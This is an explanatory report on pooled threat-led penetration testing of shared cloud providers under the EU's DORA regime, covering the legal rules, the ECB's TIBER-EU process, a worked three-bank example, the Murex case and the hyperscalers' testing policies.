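# Pooled threat-led security testing of cloud providers, from EU finance to frontier AI models

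## Why a shared cloud is hard to test

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is a covert simulated attack on an organisation's live systems. Testers plan it using intelligence about the criminals or states likely to attack that organisation. A public authority follows the test, validates its main documents and attests at the end that it met the rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the European Union's law on how financial firms manage the risks of their information and communication technology (ICT). It normally requires the largest banks, payment firms, exchanges, clearing houses and insurers to undergo these tests.

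Many of these firms rent some of the computers they depend on from cloud providers, often from one of the hyperscalers, the largest providers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud. A bank can authorise testers to attack its own systems but not Amazon's or Microsoft's, although an intruder there might also reach the bank's data. DORA therefore provides for pooled tests, which are TLPTs in which several financial entities jointly test an outside provider they share. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they keep model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, on a partner's cloud.

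### How far finance depends on outside providers

DORA requires financial firms to report major ICT incidents to their supervisors, and the first year of reports gives a rough measure of how much firms depend on third parties. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% of them to a failure at a third party (*2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents*, 2026).

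In that figure, "third party" includes other financial firms and infrastructure operators as well as ICT providers, so the share that began with a cloud or software company must be lower. Each affected firm also files its own report, so the agencies counted reports rather than separate events. They note that many small banks within one group rely on the same infrastructure and large suppliers, so a single failure can generate dozens of major incidents. This inflates the total, but the inflation is informative here because it comes from firms sharing a supplier.

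Only 10% of the incidents were cybersecurity-related, and most of the rest were ordinary breakdowns. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that the low share may mean existing safeguards are working. That may be right, but an unnoticed intrusion produces no incident report, and one purpose of a covert test is to find out whether anyone would notice an intrusion.

### Audits, penetration tests and TLPTs

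An auditor reads evidence such as policies, certificates, logs and records of who approved which change. An audit can cover a lot without putting any live system at risk. But the auditor learns only whether a control exists and whether the records show it operating, not how well it withstands someone trying to get around it.

In an ordinary penetration test, a tester attacks a system or environment, usually in isolation, and lists its technical flaws and faulty settings. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules for TLPTs under DORA, calls such tests useful but says they leave out the full course of a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people, procedures and technology. For example, a bank's payment application might pass a penetration test with no findings, yet an attacker could bypass the application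 by phoning the help desk, persuading someone to reset a password and reaching the payment records from an employee's laptop.

A TLPT is meant to catch the second kind of attack. The testers may use deception as well as technical flaws. They work on the bank's live systems, and the bank's defenders do not know that a test is under way. According to the European Commission, the test is kept secret because staff who expect an attack watch more closely than usual, which alters the result.

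### How a TLPT runs

The regulation takes its method from a framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) maintains for such tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) also serves as a handbook for firms that must carry out a TLPT under DORA.

The tested bank appoints a control team, the few people who know about the test and manage it. The team can include an outside provider's staff if the scope of the test requires them. Everyone else who defends the bank's systems, at the bank or its suppliers, is on the blue team and isn't told about the test until the attack is over. A threat intelligence provider, always an outside firm, works out who would attack the bank and how. The testers, or red team, carry out the attack. The authority assigns test managers, who can withhold recognition if the bank does not run the test properly. The ECB wants the bank to learn its strengths and weaknesses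 from the test, so there is no pass mark.

**Preparation** takes up to six months from the authority's notification. The bank chooses the critical or important functions that the test will cover. For each system that supports them, the control team sets at least one flag, an agreed target that the testers try to reach, such as a particular record in a customer database. The control team also has to assess the risks of testing live systems, hire the testers and get the authority's approval of the scope.

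Testing begins with intelligence work, which typically takes about four weeks. The intelligence provider proposes attack scenarios, and the leader of the control team selects at least three. At most one of these may be based on something other than an identified threat. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan, then attack for at least 12 weeks. According to the ECB, they usually gather information about the target, prepare tools, launch the operation, break in, move from the first compromised system to more valuable ones, and then act on the target itself.

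Twelve weeks is long for a penetration test, but real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law. If the testers get stuck, the control team can therefore give them a "leg-up", such as an account or access to an internal network, once the test managers agree. The testers report at least weekly, and the control team can suspend the attack if it risks causing damage.

**Closure** starts when the control team tells the defenders what has happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, the defenders write their own account, and the two sides replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. The bank then submits a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses the test exposed, and the authority issues its attestation. If every phase takes its full allotted time, the test lasts more than a year. The ECB treats one test every three years as the norm.

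### Who runs which part of a cloud

This works only if the bank can permit the testers to attack everything between them and the flag. In a cloud, the bank can give that permission only for the upper layers of the system.

A cloud provider divides its physical machines among many customers using virtualisation, software that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each customer's separate part is called a tenant, as is the customer. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS operates everything from the host operating system and the virtualisation layer down to the physical security of the buildings. The customer manages the "guest" operating system inside its virtual machine, its applications and data, its firewall settings, and the permissions that control who can open what.

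How security responsibilities are divided between a bank and its cloud provider depends on the service. A bank that rents a bare virtual machine from AWS must install the operating system's security updates itself. A bank that uses DynamoDB, a ready-made AWS database, leaves the operating system and the database platform to AWS but remains responsible for its data, encryption options and permissions. A bank that relies more on ready-made services therefore has a smaller share of the system that is its own to test.

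All tenants run on top of systems that the provider operates: the hardware and virtualisation, the identity system that checks who is signing in, the key-management system that holds encryption keys, and the tools the provider's staff use to administer the rest. AWS tells customers that they fully inherit some of its controls, such as those for physical security. It offers them compliance documentation, the kind of material used in an audit, so that they can do their own verification.

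### From a stolen login to the bank's database

Take an imaginary bank that keeps its customers' accounts in a cloud database. The flag is one agreed record in it. The testers could go about it like this:

| Step | What the testers do | Whose system it is | Can the bank permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trick an employee into typing a password into a false login page | The bank's employee and account | Yes |
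| 2 | Sign in to the bank's tenant with that password | The bank's account, which the provider's identity system checks | Yes, so long as they only sign in |
| 3 | Find an administrator's password that someone left in a shared file | The bank's files and settings | Yes |
| 4 | Use the administrator's permissions to read the agreed record | The bank's data | Yes: they have the flag |
| 5 | Look for a second route, out of the bank's virtual machine and into the host computer beneath it | The provider's | No |

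The first four steps exploit the bank's own people, accounts and settings, and the providers raise few obstacles to testing these. Microsoft lets customers test their own resources on Azure, its cloud, without asking first, if they follow its published rules. AWS has a similar policy for the services listed on its *Vulnerability Reporting* page. A bank can learn a lot from such a test, because a carelessly granted permission or an exposed password is enough to lose the database.

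The bank's permission ends at step 5. Microsoft requires testers who discover a vulnerability in its online services to stop and report it. Once they have shown that the flaw exists, they may not explore its internal networks, extract secrets or move on to other systems. AWS sets a similar limit. According to an AWS support article quoted in an answer on re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum, customers may not assess AWS infrastructure outside their own account, or AWS's services themselves.

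If the testers find a flaw at that boundary, they report it and the provider presumably repairs it. But the bank does not learn whether the flaw would have led to its database, or whether the provider's staff would have spotted someone using it. A real intruder would carry on past the boundary, and one who began inside the provider's systems might not need the employee's password or anything else from steps 1 to 4. The bank's control team cannot use a leg-up to get the testers further, because it cannot give them access that the bank does not have.

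The ECB recommends that firms make sure their ICT contracts allow testing on the supplier's infrastructure, or add that permission to future contracts. This may be enough when a supplier runs separate equipment for one bank. But a hyperscaler's machines also serve other customers, who are not parties to the bank's contract.

### Why one customer's consent is not enough

A TLPT is legal largely because the tested firm consents to it. The ECB points out that testers may deceive employees and collect passwords, but that a contract and the firm's full consent remove many of the legal concerns. A cloud tenant can consent to tests of what it controls, but it cannot by itself authorise an attack on the provider-run systems that every tenant depends on, where a tester's mistake could harm thousands of others.

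Providers have reasons for caution beyond self-protection, because TLPTs on live systems are dangerous even when the bank owns everything. The risks listed by the European Commission include interrupted services, system crashes, damage to critical systems, and the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. A bank may accept those risks for its own operations, but an earlier edition of Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* notes that the same infrastructure often hosts several customers' assets, so testers must confine themselves to their own.

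Liability also makes a shared cloud hard to test. When a customer runs a load test, sending heavy traffic to a system to see how it copes, AWS holds the customer responsible for any damage to AWS or its other customers, even if AWS approved the test. A load test is much simpler than a TLPT, and a negotiated TLPT could have different terms. Still, few banks would want to accept the load-test terms for an attack on the virtualisation layer of a public cloud.

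Even with permission to attack a shared cloud, a bank would struggle to judge the risk to others. The European Commission requires the control team to assess, before and throughout the attack, how the test might affect third parties and the financial system. A bank can do that for its own payment system, but it does not know which other tenants share the machines beneath its database, whether one of them is a hospital or another bank, or what would happen to them if a host computer crashed. The provider is much better placed to know. It could attack its own lower layers, probably more safely than any customer could, but its customers would then be reading evidence from a test they neither scoped nor followed.

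## The pooled test in EU financial law

In a pooled test, the provider hires the testers and so consents to the attack. One of the banks directs the test on behalf of them all, so customers don't have to rely only on the provider's own account of how well it did. Article 26(4) of DORA sets out the rule, with several conditions.

EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, listed the original 2022 text of DORA as in force on 31 August 2026. Any later amendment would appear in the consolidated version, so a firm relying on a particular clause should check both.

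### The duty to bring the provider in

Article 26(2) applies to every TLPT, pooled or not. The test must cover several or all of a bank's critical or important functions, roughly those whose failure would seriously damage the bank or its services. The bank must identify everything that supports those functions, including what it has outsourced, then assess which functions the test should cover. The authorities validate this assessment.

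A bank that runs its payments on a rented cloud must therefore list the cloud among its supporting systems, but it has more freedom in choosing what to attack. Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an unofficial edition, prints the article with the related recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Under recital 59, banks are free to decide which functions to include and how many. The European Commission requires them to give reasons for each critical function they leave out, so an authority could notice a bank steering its test away from the cloud and refuse to approve the scope. However, DORA doesn't require every test to attack a provider.

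If a provider falls within the scope, Article 26(3) makes the bank responsible for ensuring that the provider takes part, and the bank remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. This is demanding for a medium-sized bank whose provider is Amazon or Microsoft.

The bank fulfils this duty mainly through its contract with the provider. Under Article 30(3)(d), a contract for ICT services that support critical functions must oblige the provider to "participate and fully cooperate" in the bank's TLPT. A provider that signed such a contract and then refused would be in breach. Article 28(7) requires banks to make sure they can end a contract over a significant breach, but a bank with its core systems in one cloud might need years to move them, so its threat to leave is unlikely to have much effect on the provider.

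DORA also does not define full cooperation. A bank could argue that the provider must let testers attack any system that supports the bank's critical functions. The provider could reply that it cooperates by putting someone on the control team, supplying logs and letting the bank attack the bank's own tenant. The bank's reading fits Article 26(2) better, because banks must identify the supporting systems, including outsourced ones. But DORA has a special procedure for shared providers, which suggests that the legislators did not expect these providers to accept a separate attack from every customer.

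Article 30(3)(e) explicitly lets the bank and the provider agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights. The clause on TLPTs has no equivalent fallback. The closest option is the pooled test, which still involves an attack on live systems.

### When banks may pool

A bank can use a pooled test only if the provider's participation in a TLPT could reasonably be expected to harm the quality or security of services to customers outside DORA, or the confidentiality of the related data. A hospital or an online shop that uses the same cloud would be such a customer. A danger only to other EU banks does not meet the condition, because DORA covers them, and neither does a wish to share costs.

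Recital 60 would allow pooled testing "only where" such harm is expected. Article 26(4) alone could be read as describing one situation in which banks may pool tests, without excluding others. Recitals don't create binding duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so Recital 60 removes most of the doubt.

A hyperscaler should meet the condition easily, because its many customers outside finance use the same lower layers as its financial customers. A supplier that sells only to EU banks might not meet it, even though a pooled test of that supplier would probably be easier to arrange. The law therefore largely reserves pooled testing for the providers that are hardest to test.

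DORA does not explain how pooling would protect the hospital. Presumably one attack replaces several, and the provider can use what it knows about the other workloads on each machine to write limits into the testers' contract. But a tester who crashes a shared host does the same damage in a pooled test as in a test for a single bank, so most of the protection has to come from those limits rather than from the number of banks taking part.

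The bank and the provider "may agree in writing" to a pooled test, so neither can force the other into one. If the provider declines, the bank still has its duty under Article 26(3) and its cooperation clause, and it would have to negotiate an individual TLPT with a company that may have just argued that such a test endangers other customers.

Once the financial firms and the provider agree to a pooled test, the provider contracts directly with an external tester and cannot use its own security staff. Under Article 27, testers need proven expertise in this kind of attack, certification or adherence to a code of conduct, and professional indemnity insurance. But the provider is also the testers' client, so testers who want more work from it have a reason to test it less aggressively.

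DORA offsets this by putting the test under the direction of one designated financial entity. It does not define "direction", and the entity has no contract with the testers under this arrangement. To direct them in practice, the entity would need the right under the written agreement to instruct them and to receive their findings unedited by the provider.

The test must cover the relevant range of services that the participating banks buy for their critical functions. The number of banks must suit the complexity and type of those services, though DORA gives no minimum or maximum. The pooled test counts as a TLPT carried out by each participating bank, so it can satisfy the duty to test every three years for all of them.

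Under Article 26(7), the banks also remain "fully responsible" for the impact of a pooled test. A bank may have to answer to its supervisor for damage done by testers whom the provider hired and one of the bank's competitors directed. The article does not settle who would compensate the hospital, so the parties would have to settle that through their contracts and insurance, within the limits of national law.

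### The detailed rules of 2025

The three European Supervisory Authorities drafted the detailed rules in agreement with the ECB and consulted the public on them. The European Commission then adopted the rules as Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, which distinguishes pooled tests from joint tests.

A joint test is for financial entities that use the same provider within their group, or that belong to one group and share ICT systems. For example, the Italian and Austrian subsidiaries of a banking group might both use computers run by the group's own technology company. They could undergo a joint test and would not have to show that testing would endanger customers outside DORA's scope. If they moved to an outside cloud provider and wanted to test it together, with the provider hiring the testers, they would need a pooled test.

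The European Commission prefers a joint test to individual tests if the joint test saves money and effort without weakening the result. It states no such preference for pooled tests, although the potential savings are similar.

When a financial entity intends to hold a pooled test, its TLPT authority contacts the authorities of the other entities. Together, the authorities assess whether the test is feasible and suitable. They also choose the designated financial entity, taking into account the services the provider supplies to each participant and the efficiency of the test. That entity's authority leads unless the authorities agree otherwise. The other authorities can observe or assign their own test manager.

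Every participant's control team must carry out its own risk assessment and set its own safeguards. The designated entity's control team also assesses the risks of involving several entities, with help from the others. The regulation does not require the provider to write a risk assessment, although the provider alone may know which customers share a machine. The banks have to get that information through the duty to cooperate in Article 26(5) of DORA, or from provider staff who join a control team.

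Pooling may not save much paperwork. By default, every participant goes through every step of an ordinary TLPT. If three banks pooled a test, each would write its own project charter, scope document and remediation plan, and each bank's management body would approve its scope. The lead authority can waive some steps, but the regulation does not specify which ones it should waive.

The regulation also requires at least one attack scenario in a pooled test to include the provider's "relevant underlying ICT systems, processes, and technologies". This extends the test to systems that a single bank could not give testers permission to attack. How far it extends depends largely on how "relevant" is interpreted. Testers might attack the website through which customers manage their cloud accounts, but not the virtualisation layer or the encryption keys. The lead authority, which approves the scope,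 the intelligence report and the test plan, must judge whether that would be enough.

### The ECB's exceptional cases

The ECB is the TLPT authority for significant institutions, the larger banks it supervises directly. Under its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, published in November 2025, the ECB by default organises single-entity tests or joint tests within a group. It may opt for a pooled test "in exceptional cases", if the bank proposes one and the provider and other necessary parties are willing.

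The guide is not legally binding, and DORA and the 2025 regulation take precedence over it. But the ECB also appoints the test managers and issues the attestation, so a bank has little to gain from ignoring the guide.

The ECB's position is narrower than DORA's because it reserves pooled tests for "exceptional" cases. A hyperscaler will almost always have customers outside finance whom a test could harm, so under DORA alone a pooled test looks like an ordinary option. The ECB does not explain what would make a case exceptional. It may want to avoid tests with many parties and several authorities, which are harder to keep secret and use more staff, but it does not give this reason in its guide.

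The condition that the provider be willing changes less, because DORA already requires its written agreement. However, the ECB does not try to add pressure. A pooled test of a significant bank's cloud can happen only if the bank proposes it, the provider accepts it and the ECB considers the case exceptional, and none of the three has a duty to start the process.

The guide is firmer about providers' part in individual tests. Where a provider's infrastructure, processes and people are relevant to the systems under test, the ECB wants the bank to consider including them, depending on how far they support or could harm those systems. It expects the bank to prepare for the provider's involvement beforehand. If a provider refuses a pooled test, the bank should therefore still consider including the provider's systems in an individual one, although the guide does not cover what to do if the provider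 resists that too.

### Three banks and one cloud

Suppose a Spanish, a Polish and a Swedish bank all keep critical functions with one cloud provider, which also hosts a hospital. The ECB is the TLPT authority for the Spanish bank only, and the Polish and Swedish authorities are responsible for theirs. If all three were significant banks in the euro area, the ECB would be the TLPT authority for each of them and would not need to agree on a lead with anyone.

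At about the same time, the three authorities notify their banks that a TLPT is due. This takes some luck or planning because each bank has its own three-year cycle. DORA lets a competent authority change the frequency of testing where necessary, which may help align the dates.

The Spanish bank proposes a pooled test of the cloud. It cannot approach its competitors directly, because the European Commission allows only the control team, the management body, the testers, the intelligence firm and the authority to know about a planned test. So the ECB accepts the case as exceptional and contacts the Polish and Swedish authorities. The three authorities choose the Spanish bank as the designated entity because it buys the widest range of services from the provider, and the ECB acts as lead authority.

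**Contracts.** Each bank has three months from notification to submit its project charter and the name of its control team leader. Each also signs an agreement with the provider that sets out which systems the testers may attack, who can stop them and who bears the loss if the hospital's systems fail. By now, a few of the provider's lawyers and senior security staff must know about the test. Two of its engineers join the Spanish bank's control team.

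The provider then signs a contract with the testing firm. In this example, the Spanish bank signs a separate contract for the threat intelligence on behalf of the pool, because the European Commission defines the intelligence firm as one that the financial entity contracts.

Before the provider hires the testers, the Spanish bank's control team checks their qualifications. The testers need at least five references from earlier assignments, and their team must include a manager with at least five years of experience and two testers with at least two years each. The ECB can block the choice. The regulation is written as if the control team does the contracting, but Article 26(4) gives that step to the provider.

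Neither DORA nor the regulation determines who pays. The testing firm bills the provider, because the provider is its client. The three banks have agreed to reimburse the provider for the fee in proportion to what each spends on its services, and they share the cost of the intelligence firm. A different pool could have the provider pay the whole bill.

By the sixth month, each bank's management body has approved its own scope document. The Spanish bank includes payments, the Polish bank customer accounts, and the Swedish bank securities trading. Each bank sets a flag, a target for the testers to reach, in its own systems. The banks also agree on a flag for the provider, a dummy encryption key planted in its live key-management system for the test.

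From the intelligence firm's proposals, the banks choose three scenarios:

- Criminals trick an employee of the Spanish bank into revealing a password and try to stop its payments.
- Fraudsters use a carelessly granted permission to alter records at the Polish and Swedish banks.
- A state-backed group takes over the account of an engineer at the provider and looks for the dummy key.

Together, these cover the availability, integrity and confidentiality of data, as the European Commission requires, but only the last one attacks the systems the provider runs. If the parties had given the engineer's account little access and few weeks of testing, the pooled test would mostly have been three ordinary bank tests run in parallel.

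The length of the active testing phase must suit the number of banks and providers, so here it lasts 16 weeks instead of the minimum 12. The testers fail to trick any of the provider's engineers in the first month. With the test managers' approval, the control team then gives the testers an ordinary engineer's account as a leg-up. A single bank testing its own tenant would not have had such an account to give.

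The provider's defenders notice unusual activity in week 11. The control team keeps the alarm from spreading, and the test managers approve a way to continue in secret. In week 14, the testers find a route to the key that passes through a machine also used by the hospital, and they stop.

The regulation lets the leader of the control team suspend a test that threatens data or services, but each of the three banks has its own control team and leader. The written agreement needs to establish whose order the testers must obey, and whether the provider can stop them without asking a bank. In this example, anyone on the control teams can halt the attack, but only the Spanish leader can restart it, with the ECB's consent. The testers leave the hospital's machine alone and discuss the untested route with the defenders after the attack.

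The testers report that the provider's engineers could see more systems than their jobs required, and that the Polish bank had given too many employees access to customer accounts. The Swedish bank has an obvious interest in the finding about the provider, but the Polish bank would probably prefer not to share the finding about its own employees with the Swedish bank.

The regulation does not specify how a pool should divide its findings. Test managers can ask for a version without sensitive information, but that does not determine which findings each bank sees. In this example, the parties agree to divide the findings into a common part about the provider and a separate part about each bank. The defenders at the banks and the provider receive the parts that concern them, write their own accounts of the attack and replay it with the testers.

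Each bank must then submit a summary and a remediation plan. For every finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, its expected completion and the bank staff or functions responsible for it. This works well for the Polish bank's excessive permissions, but not for the access held by the provider's engineers, which no bank employee can change. The regulation does not require the provider to submit its own plan, though each bank can name someone to press the provider for a repair. EU overseers have separate powers over providers designated as critical.

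The ECB gives all three banks an attestation about 18 months after the first notification. It records the dates of the test, the functions covered, the other banks, the provider and the length of the attack. It does not have to include the findings. The attestation is addressed to the banks, so the provider does not get a certificate of its own security.

The arrangements in this example are as follows. The law leaves the payments and the split of the findings to the parties.

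| | Signs | Pays | Knows during the attack | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish bank (designated) | Agreement with the provider; contract with the intelligence firm | A share of both firms' fees | Control team and management body | Findings on the provider and on itself; attestation |
| Polish and Swedish banks | Agreements with the provider | A share of both firms' fees | Control teams and management bodies | Findings on the provider and on themselves; attestation |
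| Cloud provider | Agreements with the banks; contract with the testers | The testers' bill, which the banks refund | Its signatories and the engineers on the control team | Findings on itself |
| TLPT authorities | No commercial contract; the ECB approves the main documents | Their own staff | Test managers | Test reports, summaries and remediation plans |

### Murex and the public record

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body whose members include large banks, publicly discussed a real pooled test in 2024. AFME's *DORA* (2024) reports on a workshop it held on 23 April that year with Murex, which makes trading and risk software for banks. More than 90 people from AFME's membership took part.

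According to AFME, Murex was then conducting a pooled TLPT of the hosted version of its MX.3 software. Jean Al Zreibi, who managed governance, risk and compliance for that service, described some advantages of pooling and what remained unclear in DORA. AFME's account does not include the names of participating banks or the test's scope, findings or end date.

The workshop took place before DORA began to apply on 17 January 2025, so Murex was not conducting a mandatory TLPT under Article 26. The case shows that a provider was willing to try the approach, but it doesn't show how the later rules work.

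Murex also differs from a hyperscaler. *Best vendor for system support and implementation*, an award article on the trade site Risk.net, describes its hosted service as single-tenant, meaning that each customer has a separate installation, so testers who damage one are less likely to harm other customers. Amazon reported in September 2025 that Murex was delivering managed services on AWS. A pooled test of software hosted there could examine what Murex runs, but Murex, as a tenant, could not authorise an attack on Amazon's underlying systems.

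AFME expected firms to hesitate to show competitors their weaknesses, and feared they would respond with shallow tests they were confident of passing. Some participants also wanted strict safeguards for restricted information, since sharing it could breach confidentiality agreements. The 2025 regulation partly addresses these concerns by letting test managers keep sensitive information out of the reports. If all the banks and the provider prefer a shallow test, the regulation does little to prevent one beyond requiring the authority to approve the scope and the plan.

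The participants also expected that choosing what to attack would be difficult. They had learned more from TLPTs that examined a few functions in depth, while a pooled scenario must be relevant to several banks. The banks have the provider in common, but each might want to review and approve every change. One suggestion was for regulators to look for common features in banks' individual tests and bring those banks together, though AFME doubted that regulators had the staff.

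Having a lead authority and a designated entity should reduce the risk of endless approvals, but the requirement that each bank normally follow every step increases it. AFME also asked the authorities to issue separate operational guidance before introducing pooled tests. The ECB's 2025 guide explains the ordinary TLPT process at length but covers pooled tests in only one sentence.

AFME did see benefits for banks that now test the same supplier separately. They could share one exercise and its cost, and draw on the supplier's technical knowledge. The savings would be greatest if the lead authority removed duplicate steps. The supplier's knowledge would be useful even without savings, because a bank can't plan a realistic attack on systems whose layout it doesn't know.

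Murex later said that KPMG had examined the controls of its hosted service for July to December 2024 and noted no exceptions. The resulting SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports are a form of audit assurance. Although they are also called attestations, they do not certify a TLPT or show whether Murex finished its pooled test or what the testers found.

AFME's account shows that a pooled test was under way in April 2024, but not that anyone completed one. A lack of published results would be weak evidence that no pool has finished a test since, because the European Commission restricts who may know about a test and wants participants to use code names where possible. Under its regulation, the tested banks receive the attestation and must pass it to their supervisors, but nobody is required to publish it.

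## What cloud providers allow and what they refuse

Murex took part in a pooled test before DORA applied. A bank that wants a hyperscaler to do the same must start from the provider's standard customer rules and negotiate an exception. By default, all three hyperscalers bar customers' testers from provider-run systems, but they differ in how much information they want beforehand and how close to those systems they let testers get.

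### What a customer may attack

Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for penetration tests on Azure in June 2017. A bank that hires an outside firm must authorise the firm in writing, and Microsoft will not do so on the bank's behalf. The firm can then scan and attack the bank's virtual machines, web applications and programming interfaces. Red-team exercises fall under the same rules, so a bank can run the part of a TLPT that stays inside its own Azure tenant without telling Microsoft.

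Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* similarly allows customers to run penetration tests without contacting Google first, provided that they follow Google's terms and affect only their own projects, the units into which Google divides a customer's resources. The FAQ is undated and still refers to G Suite, the former name of Google Workspace, so a bank should confirm in its contract that this permission applies.

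AWS is stricter about the kind of test that DORA requires. Customers can run ordinary penetration tests on their own resources without approval, but AWS classes red-team exercises, simulated phishing and malware testing as "simulated events". For these, the customer must request permission on a form and describe the plan, its risks and the desired outcome. A TLPT is a red-team exercise and will often involve phishing or malware, so a bank would need AWS's permission even for an attack within its own tenant.

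The form makes a test harder to keep secret. In an early post on its news blog, AWS said that penetration tests normally violated its acceptable use policy because they are "often indistinguishable from real attacks". It set up a permission procedure so that it would not treat a test as an attack on the customer's machines. A TLPT has to stay covert, so the people at AWS who approve it would have to keep it secret from the people who watch for attacks.

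Under Microsoft's lighter rule, legitimate tests still sometimes trigger abuse notices, because Microsoft runs automated abuse detection on traffic into and out of Azure. The customer should then reply with proof of authorisation. During a TLPT, the control team has to make sure that such a notice reaches one of its own members, because an ordinary cloud administrator who received it might realise that a test was under way. Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt an attack whether or not it is part of a valid test. An interruption can delay the testers, but it also makes the exercise more realistic, since a criminal would face the same defences.

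In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, attackers try to overwhelm a system with traffic from many machines at once. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* normally allows only AWS-approved firms to simulate one. The simulation cannot exceed 20 gigabits or 50,000 requests per second, and AWS can order the firm to stop at any time. Microsoft bars customers from testing denial of service themselves but refers them to four firms that offer controlled simulations.

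Of the standing rules, these arrangements come closest to a pooled test, because the provider approves an outside tester, limits the attack and can halt it. But nobody can state in advance how much damage a tester might do while exploring an identity system, whereas AWS can quantify a flood of traffic.

Google's acceptable use policy sets broader limits. Customers may not use its services for phishing, disrupt them for others or test them for vulnerabilities unless their contract allows it. The three companies' rules compare as follows.

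| Activity | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test of the customer's own resources | No approval for listed services | No approval on Azure | No notice |
| Red-team exercise in the customer's own tenant | Permission needed | No approval on Azure | No separate rule in the FAQ |
| Phishing | Permission needed for a simulation | Barred against Microsoft's staff or from Microsoft's services | Barred from Google's services |
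| Flooding a system with traffic | Approved firms, within limits | Approved firms' simulations only | Barred if it disrupts the services |
| Attacking provider-run systems | Barred | Barred beyond proof that a flaw exists | Barred unless the contract permits it |

### Where permission ends

Microsoft explicitly encourages testers to try to break out of shared containers, the sealed compartments where services such as Azure Functions run customers' programs. Testers may also set up trial tenants and try to get from one to another. If they break out of a container, they must stop at once and report it, so a bank can learn only whether an escape is possible.

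Testers may not phish Microsoft's employees or use anyone else's credentials, even passwords that have leaked publicly. These rules would have blocked the third scenario in the three-bank example, in which the testers tried to deceive the provider's engineers and then used an engineer's account. Real attackers use both methods, so a test under the standing rules leaves out an obvious way into the provider.

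Providers can waive these bans, however. Microsoft forbids testers to compromise data or property "without explicit written consent from the owner". Microsoft owns the lower layers of its cloud, so it can give that consent. Google exempts tests "expressly permitted in the Agreement", meaning the customer's contract. AWS's brief guidance has no such exception, but AWS could also grant one by contract.

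A bank must therefore read its contract together with the provider's public rules. DORA requires a provider that supports a critical function to promise cooperation in TLPTs, but the bank may also have promised to follow the provider's acceptable use policy. If the promise to cooperate is general, the two sides might argue over which clause prevails. A clause that names the systems that testers may attack and states that it overrides the public rules would prevent this.

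AWS allows no customer penetration tests of at least one service, its contact-centre service Connect Customer, because of the inherent risk of damage. It cites its own testing routine and tells customers with security requirements to ask their account team. A bank that takes customers' calls through Connect Customer would need a special agreement to include the service in a TLPT.

### How much resistance the evidence shows

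A provider can refuse a test, restrict it, or offer a substitute such as an audit certificate. The published rules contain examples of each, but they apply to every customer, so they don't show how a provider would respond to a bank that asks for a TLPT because the law requires one.

AWS favoured pooled tests for cloud providers in March 2024, when the European Supervisory Authorities were consulting on the draft TLPT rules, according to its own summary of its response. It argued that pooling avoids duplicated effort, reduces the risk to customers and suits the complexity of cloud systems. It also wanted providers to be more involved in TLPTs and raised no objection in principle to banks testing cloud services.

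AWS was thus more favourable to pooling than the ECB, which reserves pooled tests for exceptional cases. A bank that keeps its critical systems on AWS might find its supervisor harder to persuade than its provider. But a general preference for pooling commits AWS to little, because DORA lets it decline any particular pooled test. It must still cooperate in an individual TLPT by a bank whose critical functions it supports. Granting the request for more involvement could help or harm a test, because engineers who know the layout can make an attack safer and more realistic but can also steer it away from a weak spot.

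AWS did not specify in its summary which of its own systems it would let testers attack. A bank also cannot infer from AWS's position what Microsoft or Google would accept.

SIFMA's *Navigating Regulatory Challenges in Cloud Services Agreements* (2024) describes contract negotiations from the banks' side. SIFMA, an American trade association for broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, wrote the paper with the law firm Bortstein Legal Group. Banks often want an unrestricted right to audit a provider's premises, data centres and systems. Providers commonly try to meet banks' security requirements by promising to keep their controls in line with their latest SOC 2 report, the kind of audit report that KPMG wrote for Murex.

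SIFMA recommends that providers share the results of their own penetration tests and let banks run their own. Banks may accept conditions on these tests if the contract spells them out. This suggests the two sides were negotiating terms, though SIFMA does not report how often providers agreed.

According to SIFMA, cloud providers often resist letting customers take part in business continuity tests, in which a provider rehearses keeping its service running through a disaster. They may offer only summaries of their plans and results, citing security and confidentiality. A provider that won't let a bank join these tests is unlikely to let the bank's testers into its key-management system.

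But SIFMA uses "cloud providers" broadly enough to include consultants and law firms that depend on another company's cloud, and it does not name the companies that resisted. The paper is good evidence that financial firms struggle to get the right to test their suppliers and to get detailed results from them, but much weaker evidence about Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

AWS and SIFMA wrote in March 2024, ten months before DORA applied, so neither could report how a hyperscaler responded to a mandatory TLPT. The restrictions on ordinary customers are well documented, as are some cases in which audit reports and summaries replaced direct testing. There would probably be little public evidence if a provider refused a DORA test, because TLPTs are kept secret.

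### Risks to other customers

AWS warned the European Supervisory Authorities that a badly handled TLPT could harm customers' data, including that of customers outside the test. This is the providers' most serious objection, because a hospital on the same cloud has not agreed to take part and gains little from an EU bank's compliance with DORA.

Yet providers already attack their own live systems. An older version of Microsoft's Azure security guidance referred customers to the company's own red teaming and "live site penetration testing" of the infrastructure it manages. If Microsoft's staff can do this safely enough, some attacks on a live cloud can be acceptable despite the danger. The danger is still a reason to choose the attackers carefully, limit what they do and let the provider stop them quickly. Outside testers would need tighter limits than the provider's staff, at least at first,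 because they know less about the systems.

AWS argues that it is well placed to help design realistic attacks that don't put customers' data at unnecessary risk. But in the same response, when discussing incident reports, it says it lacks visibility into the data that customers upload. Google tells customers that it cannot see what they have installed on their virtual machines. A provider may therefore know that two tenants share a host computer without knowing that one of them keeps patients' records there. The safest rule for testers would be to treat every neighbouring tenant as though it held such records.

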